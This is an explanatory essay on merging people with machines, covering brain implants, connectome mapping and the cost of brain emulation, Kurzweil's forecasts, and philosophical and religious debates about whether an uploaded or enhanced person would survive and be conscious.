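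Neuralink received a patent in November 2026 for a different kind of connection. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes neurons that technicians would grow outside the body and lay on the brain's surface, where they would form their own connections. A computer could then send them signals with light. A patent shows that the idea is new, but not that it works in people.

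### Copying the brain

The most ambitious form of merger would reproduce a whole brain in software. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into recording the brain's activity, mapping its structure and building computer models of it. Mapping has produced the best-known results, called connectomes, which show which neurons connect to which. Scientists make a connectome by cutting a preserved brain into extremely thin slices, photographing them with an electron microscope and tracing every fibre from slice to slice.

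| Brain or sample | Year of map | Cells | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole nervous system of a roundworm | 1986 | 302 neurons | About 7,000 |
| Whole brain of an adult fruit fly | 2024 | 139,255 neurons | Over 50 million |
| Cubic millimetre of human cortex | 2024 | About 57,000 cells | About 150 million |
| Cubic millimetre of mouse cortex | 2025 | Over 200,000 cells | About 520 million |
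| Whole human brain | None | 86 billion neurons | About 100 trillion |

The human sample came to 1.4 petabytes of data. A whole human brain is about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so scanning it at the same resolution would produce about 1.7 million petabytes. Labour would be a larger problem. People spent about 33 working years correcting the computer's tracing of the fly brain. At the same rate per neuron, a human brain would take 20 million working years, or about $1 trillion at $50,000 a year. Better software will cut that cost, but human neurons are much longer and more branched than a fly's, which would raise it.

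A connectome shows where two neurons meet, but it doesn't directly show how strongly one affects the other, how that changes with learning, or which chemicals are circulating at the time. Scientists have had the roundworm's wiring diagram for 40 years, but they still can't reproduce all its behaviour. In 2023, Randi and colleagues activated the worm's neurons one at a time and found that signals often didn't spread as expected from the wiring, partly because neurons release chemicals that act at a distance.

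Wiring alone can still explain some behaviour. In 2024, Shiu and colleagues simulated the fly's brain with a simple rule, in which each neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The model correctly predicted several of the neurons that respond to sugar and trigger feeding. But it simulates only feeding and grooming in response to cues, and it doesn't learn, so it is far from a copy of a particular fly.

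Computing power may be a smaller obstacle than recording a particular person's brain. A Chinese team has simulated 86 billion simplified neurons, as many as a person has, on about 14,000 graphics chips. The team estimated the connections from brain scans, and the simulation doesn't contain anyone's memories. Zheng and Meister's estimate suggests that a person's memories might take up little space. Someone who absorbed ten bits a second, day and night, for 100 years would acquire less than four gigabytes, whereas recording every connection in the brain would take about 50,000 gigabytes. But nobody knows how to find the memories among the brain's 100 trillion connections, so copying them would mean recording nearly everything.

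### Would the human part help or get in the way?

Machines are improving much faster than the links between machines and people. The best cursor speeds rose less than threefold between 2017 and 2026. METR's time horizon, which measures something quite different, grew more than a thousandfold between 2022 and 2026.

A slow link isn't always a handicap. At ten bits a second, a person can choose one of 1,000 goals in a second, and an AI might then work on it for a day. Over eight hours, she could send 36 kilobytes, about as much information as a short novel contains. That is plenty for explaining what she wants but far too little for supervising everything the machine does. Most people read about four words a second, so an AI that writes 100 words a second produces text 25 times faster than its user can read it, and a thousand copies would produce it 25,000 times faster. An implant would help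 little if reading speed is limited by understanding rather than eyesight.

The team experiments support the same distinction. People add most where they are better than the AI or know something it doesn't, including what they themselves want. They tend to make the result worse when they overrule a stronger system. As AI improves, people will have these advantages on fewer tasks, so a person who insists on approving every step would hold back the joined system more each year.

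Supporters of merging people with machines could reply that the limit applies to biological brains. A copied brain running 100 times faster might think at 1,000 bits a second and keep up with machines much better. This fits Chalmers's view that people would have to give up their biological core to match machines, but it relies on brain copying, the route furthest from working. Whether such a copy would be the same person is a separate question.

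### Kurzweil's dates

None of Kurzweil's main dates for merger has arrived, so they can be compared only with progress so far.

| Forecast | Date | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth links to the brain, with implants for better perception, memory and reasoning coming into use | 2029 | Experimental implants restore lost abilities at up to about ten bits a second |
| Microscopic robots connect the brain to computers in the cloud | 2030s | Nobody has built such robots |
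| Successful copying of a human brain | End of the 2030s | Scientists have mapped a fly's brain and partly simulated it |
| Merger multiplies human intelligence a billionfold | 2045 | Working with AI helps people, but often does worse than AI alone |

The first forecast, from *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), looks years too early. Regulators would have to approve implants for healthy people, and even Neuralink's pivotal trial covers only people with ALS. Kurzweil's forecast that machines will match people at everything by 2029 has held up much better than his forecasts about joining people to machines.

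In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil called the end of the 2030s a "conservative" date for copying a brain. The largest complete connectome, a map of the connections between neurons, grew from 302 neurons in 1986 to 139,255 in 2024, doubling about every four years and four months. At that pace, a human connectome would arrive shortly after 2100. To finish one by the end of 2039, scientists would have to double the size of the largest map every eight months from now on. The historical trend rests on only two data points, and AI could speed up the tracing of neurons enormously, but it would speed up the microscopes less. Imaging a cubic millimetre of human cortex took 326 days. At that rate, one microscope would need about a million years to image a whole brain, and 10,000 would need about a century.

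## Would a person survive merging with a greater mind, and would it be good?

Nobody knows whether a person who became software would survive, because the answer depends on unsettled questions about personal identity and consciousness. Gradually replacing the brain seems more likely to preserve the person than scanning and copying it. Merging with a much greater mind would also change what a person thinks and cares about, and some of the strongest objections to merging would apply even if everyone agreed the person had survived.

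### The case for merger

Kurzweil regards a person as a pattern. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he compares himself to the shape water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. The water changes every moment, but the shape can last for years. Bodies also replace much of their material, so he thinks swapping neurons for more durable parts would continue something that already happens. He expects the change to be too gradual for anyone to notice a moment of transfer.

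Kurzweil also expects the merger to make people greater. *The Singularity Is a Mirror* (Morgan, 2025), a hostile review of his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, quotes his prediction that virtual neurons in the cloud will give people "millions of times the computational power that our biology gave us." Kurzweil thinks that the growth of the neocortex made language, art and science possible, and that another expansion would bring abilities people can't yet imagine.

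Musk and Altman make a more defensive argument. Musk warned in 2016 that without a fast link to the brain, people could become something like house cats to a far more intelligent AI. In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Altman argued that two species competing for dominance would come into conflict, so a merger was probably the best outcome people could hope for. Both assume that someone will build superhuman AI anyway, so they need to show only that merging is better than being left behind.

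Their argument has a gap. If the added part of a mind has a million times the brain's computing power, the brain could stay in charge only if engineers knew how to make the larger part serve the smaller one. Engineers who knew that could also build a separate AI that served people just as well, so nobody would have to merge for safety. If engineers don't know how, merging offers little protection. A supporter could answer that people who grew along with the machine would understand it better than outsiders. That would help only if they could keep up with it, and the links between brains and computers are still slow.

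The hope of joining a greater mind is older than modern computers. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit priest and palaeontologist, argued in *The Phenomenon of Man* (1955) that evolution had covered the Earth first with life and then with a layer of thought, which he called the noosphere. He expected this layer to draw together as people multiplied and communicated more, and to converge on God at the "Omega Point". He insisted that a true union makes its members more distinct, as love can make two people more fully themselves.

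The book appeared only after his death because the Church had refused him permission to publish it. In 1962 the Vatican warned of serious errors in his work, though later popes cited him with approval. His idea of convergence is a religious hope that he supports with an analogy to evolution, and it doesn't explain how two minds could become one.

### Gradual replacement and copying

Chalmers explores survival through an imaginary man called Dave. In the gradual version, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain every month with silicon circuits that respond to every signal exactly as the old cells did. Dave behaves as he always has and notices nothing. After 100 months, he has no biological brain left. Losing 1% of the old material seems too small a change to end a life, so it is hard to believe that he died in any particular month. If he survives every replacement, he survives the whole process.

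In the copying version, a machine scans Dave's whole brain in an afternoon and starts a program that works just like it. The scan does no harm, so there is now a BioDave in the old body and a DigiDave in the computer. Both remember Dave's childhood. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave and keeps his house and his friends, while DigiDave is a copy. If the scan instead destroys the brain, DigiDave is exactly the same as before. It would be strange if killing BioDave turned the copy into the original, so it seems that Dave is dead.

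The two stories can end with identical machines that hold the same memories. If Dave survives in one story but not in the other, his survival must depend on how the machine came about. Chalmers makes the puzzle harder by speeding up the replacement. If Dave can survive a change that takes eight years, he can presumably survive one that takes hours or minutes. But replacing every neuron at once looks very much like destroying the brain and starting a copy.

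The main theories of identity give different verdicts.

| What makes someone the same person | Gradual replacement | Copy, original destroyed | Copy, original kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same living brain or organism | Dave dies | Dave dies | Dave survives as BioDave |
| A chain of memories and other mental links | Dave survives | Dave survives | Both have a claim to be Dave |
| Being the closest continuation of the earlier person | Dave survives | Dave survives as DigiDave | Dave survives as BioDave |

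The last theory avoids having two Daves, but it implies that whether DigiDave is Dave depends on what happened to a different body in another room.

Philosophers are divided on whether a person would survive being duplicated or uploaded. Chalmers reports a 2009 survey that asked 931 of them about teletransportation, which destroys a body and builds a duplicate from new matter. 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and 31% that he dies. A follow-up survey in 2020 asked directly about uploading, and just over half chose death, about twice as many as chose survival. Chalmers leans towards optimism but would hesitate before a procedure that destroyed his brain. He is reasonably confident that he would survive gradual replacement, and would choose it over life in an increasingly slow biological body.

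The philosopher Susan Schneider is more pessimistic. In *Artificial You* (2019), she argues that a program is abstract, like an equation, whereas a mind is a particular thing at a time and place, so copying the program doesn't move the mind. People also follow a continuous path through space, so Dave can't jump from his skull to a computer across the room, especially if he is still sitting in the chair. Schneider also has doubts about gradual replacement, and warns that someone who merged with a machine to live longer might die in the process.

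She is right that a mind isn't an abstract program, but DigiDave would also be a particular thing, since he would run on particular chips. A defender of uploading can say that Dave is a process that passes from one set of parts to another, as a wave passes through water. That reply works for gradual replacement, in which the process never stops, but much less well for copying, because the original process is still there.

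### Does it matter who survives?

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that identity isn't what matters in survival. He imagined surgeons moving each half of a brain into a different body, so that two people wake up with the patient's memories and character. They are separate people, so they can't both be the patient. Yet if only one half had been moved successfully, most people would say the patient had survived, and a second success can hardly be as bad as death. Parfit concluded that people should care about the psychological links between their present and future selves, and that these links can connect one person to more than one future person. Once Dave knows what links him to DigiDave, there is no further fact about whether DigiDave is "really" him.

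This makes copying less frightening, but it raises a new doubt about joining a greater mind. Parfit distinguished an unbroken chain of links from direct connections, such as remembering last summer or still holding last year's aims. If each stage of enlarging a person's mind preserved 99% of her remaining direct connections to her original self, about 37% would be left after 100 stages and less than 1% after 500, even though no single stage changed much.

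Small steps alone don't preserve a person, as another of Parfit's examples shows. He imagined a range of operations, each replacing slightly more of his cells than the one before, with the last producing a duplicate of the film star Greta Garbo. That duplicate clearly isn't Parfit. If Dave survives gradual replacement, he does so because each new part does what the old part did. A merger that made him a million times more capable could not meet that condition. Chalmers still thinks a person could survive a complete overhaul of the mind if every stage kept reasonable psychological continuity with the one before. Ordinary aging offers some support for this view, since a woman of 70 may have little in common with the child she once was.

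Transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, usually defend uploading by saying that a person is just a pattern. But *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* argues that their usual reason for wanting to become posthuman makes sense only if a person is something more, because if Parfit is right, personal survival isn't what matters.

Parfit took seriously a moderate view that offers a way out of the dilemma. On this view, psychological links alone give people a reason to care about their future selves. Someone could also want a wiser being to exist and continue her work without expecting to be that being, but her hope would then be more like a parent's hope for a child than a wish to live forever.

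### Would the result be conscious?

Dave might have reason to care about DigiDave's future, but only if DigiDave has experiences. Chalmers argues that he would, using the version in which surgeons replace Dave's brain gradually. During the replacement, Dave's consciousness must vanish suddenly, fade, or remain. If it vanished suddenly, a single neuron could make the difference between a full inner life and none. If it faded, Dave might still describe bright colours while seeing only black and white, and be completely wrong about his own experience. Chalmers finds both possibilities very hard to believe and concludes that Dave would stay conscious throughout.

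The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks consciousness may depend on being alive. In *Being You* (2021), he argues that the brain's most basic job is to keep the body going by constantly predicting and regulating things like heartbeat and blood chemistry. He thinks emotion and the sense of self grow out of this work. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he adds that what a brain does can't be neatly separated from what it is made of, the way software can be separated from hardware. Simulating a brain might not produce feeling, just as simulating a storm doesn't make anything wet. Seth doesn't claim to have proved this, but he thinks current kinds of AI are unlikely to be conscious.

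Chalmers uses the same example of a storm but draws a different conclusion. Wetness depends on the material, but some properties depend only on organisation, so a simulated computer really is a computer. He thinks consciousness also depends only on organisation.

His argument from Dave assumes that a circuit can perfectly replace a neuron, and Seth has good grounds to question this. Neurons use energy and respond to hormones, and some may fire partly to clear away waste, so a perfect replacement might have to be alive. Dave's testimony couldn't settle whether his experience has faded, because in the story he must say the same things either way.

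Schneider has proposed a test in which surgeons would temporarily replace a small part of a patient's brain with a chip and ask her whether any of her experience had disappeared. If she reported a loss that no better chip could repair, that would be evidence against chips of that type. If she reported no loss, that would be weaker evidence in their favor, since a good enough chip might produce the same report without the experience.

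Seth's argument is a stronger objection to uploading than to implants. Someone with an implant still has a living brain and body, so any experience that depends on them can continue.

In *Humanity's End* (2010), the philosopher Nicholas Agar offers a version of Pascal's wager for anyone who has to decide about uploading before knowing whether they would survive it. A person who uploads loses everything if the process ends her consciousness. Otherwise she gains only the difference between an uploaded life and the best biological life available, which future medicine may have made long and healthy. If she thinks she has a 50% chance of surviving, the uploaded life must be worth more than twice the biological one to justify the risk, and at 25% more than four times as much. Someone with a month to live has much less to lose, so the bet is very different for them.

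### Information, crowds and radical enhancement

N. Katherine Hayles, a literary scholar, objects to the idea that a mind is information that could exist without a body. In *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), she describes her shock at reading Moravec's plan to load minds into computers. Moravec had written that he was the pattern and process in his head and body, and that the rest was "mere jelly".

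Hayles traces this view partly to the 1940s, when engineers began to measure information without regard to its meaning or to what carried it. That was useful for designing telephone systems, but she argues that people then mistook the abstraction for a fact about the world. Information always exists in something, such as ink, brain tissue or silicon, and the material affects what it can do.

Supporters of uploading can accept much of this. Kurzweil agrees that an uploaded mind would need some kind of body, because so much human thought concerns physical needs. Hayles's criticism still shows that copying a brain isn't enough to copy a person, and that whoever designed the new body would also shape the person.

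The computer scientist Jaron Lanier is more worried about pooling minds. In *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010), he argues that people who treat a network as a mind start to treat its members as parts. An online service can gather millions of contributions, remove the names and context, and present the mixture as if it came from a single source. The contributors lose credit and often income, and readers can no longer see the point of view that gave each contribution its meaning. Lanier wrote before today's chatbots, but his description fits them well.

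Teilhard would answer that a true union preserves differences. Whether a real merger did so would depend on its design, such as whether members could keep some thoughts private, disagree with the others, and leave. Lanier's examples suggest that the owners of a network can profit without offering any of these freedoms.

Agar's main objection is to enhancement far beyond anything people have achieved. He holds that many experiences and relationships are valuable for beings like us but might have no value for very different beings. If two friends met for dinner and one now thought a million times faster than the other, a two-hour conversation would seem to the faster thinker to last more than 200 years. She might be happy with her new life, but she would be judging it by new values that her earlier self may have had good reason not to want.

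But people do outgrow things they love, and few adults wish they still cared about their childhood games. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord (2006) proposed a "reversal test" for objections like Agar's. Anyone who thinks that more of an ability would be bad should say whether less of it would be good. If they think neither would be good, they need to explain why the present level is the best one. Agar's explanation is that people formed their attachments at the present level. That gives people now alive a reason to refuse radical enhancement, but a weaker one to future generations, who could form different attachments.

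### Religious objections

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on AI by two of its departments, holds that body and soul form a single nature and that people think as whole persons, so intelligence isn't a part that someone could extract. It also describes intelligence as relational, because people learn with and through one another. They gain wisdom from an illness, an embrace after a quarrel, or even a sunset. The note says that no device working only with data can match this, and it regards AI as performing tasks without thinking.

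The claim that AI doesn't think follows largely from how the note defines intelligence, so it is little help in predicting which tasks machines will master. The note says that the human spirit doesn't know things in its normal way without a body, but it doesn't rule out a mind without a body, and Catholics believe that souls survive death. The Vatican's moral argument is stronger. People who equate intelligence with performing tasks may start to value one another by performance, whereas the note says that an unconscious patient has the same dignity as anyone else.

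The International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026), which Pope Leo XIV approved for publication but didn't write, criticises transhumanism. It asks whether "resentment" towards real life is a good starting point for progress, and warns that a dream of perfection could make ordinary people seem superfluous. It also objects to treating the body as something a person owns and can remodel at will.

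In May 2026, Leo released his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, a formal letter of papal teaching. According to Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026), he warns in it that the AI race could become a new Tower of Babel, a dazzling achievement that concentrates power and turns people into data points.

Morgan goes further and argues that merger is impossible, because soul and mind are immaterial and silicon can never reproduce them. He adds that people would have to become computers or computers would have to become people, leaving nothing to merge. His first argument will persuade only readers who already believe in an immaterial soul. The second is a false choice, since a cochlear implant works with a nerve without either becoming the other.

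### Extended minds and imperfect bodies

Some philosophers reply that minds have never been confined to bodies. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers compare two people on their way to a museum in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook that he always carries and automatically trusts. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so it is part of his mind. If they are right, people have been merging with their tools since the invention of writing, and a brain implant would be another example.

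The example supports some kinds of merger better than others. Otto's notebook changes only when he writes in it, whereas a company can change an AI system overnight and may have trained it to serve the company's interests as well as his. If he can't trust the system as he trusts his own memory, it doesn't meet the conditions that made the notebook part of his mind. The argument also makes uploading harder, because if some of Otto's mind is in his notebook, a scan of his brain leaves part of him out.

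Disabled people have practical reasons to distrust the idea of a natural body that machines would spoil. When someone with ALS uses a speech implant to talk to his family, the machine supports the relationships that the Vatican wants to protect. *Antiqua et Nova* welcomes technology that has relieved human suffering, and the International Theological Commission accepts that medical advances have brought obvious gains, but both object to enhancement that has no limit.

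But disabled people don't all want the same thing. Many Deaf people see sign language as the basis of a culture, and some have opposed giving cochlear implants to children too young to decide for themselves. Their example supports a right to choose, including the right to refuse.

Staying in our present bodies can also do us great harm. About 57 million people had dementia in 2021, according to the World Health Organization. The disease is a hard case for anyone who rejects merger to protect the self, because it already destroys the patient's memories and character. Someone in the early stages might reasonably accept an artificial replacement for failing tissue, even with some doubt about whether it would preserve her. A copy would be a less obvious remedy, since the original patient might still go through the whole illness.

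### Which objections would stand if merger worked?

If engineers succeeded, and merged people were conscious, kept their memories and felt like themselves, Seth's doubt would no longer apply. Hayles's objection would be much weaker if the merged people's new bodies suited them, and so would the religious claim that machines can't share human understanding.

Schneider's objection to copying would remain. A perfect copy of Dave would sincerely say that he was Dave even if Dave had died, so no number of people saying they had survived could show that she was wrong. Parfit would reply that these people had kept everything worth keeping, and no experiment could decide between the two views.

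Agar's objection would become stronger the more successfully a merger enlarged people, because they might then care less about their former lives and friends. Lanier's objection would depend on who owned the system and what rights its members had, because even a technically perfect merger could let a company read its members' thoughts or charge them for access to their own memories.

The religious concern about dignity would also remain, and many people without religious beliefs share it. If merged people did all the most valued work, anyone who refused to merge or couldn't afford to would depend on merged people's goodwill. The problem is worse if, as Musk and Altman argue, people have to merge to avoid being left behind, because merging would then be a much less free choice than supporters promise.
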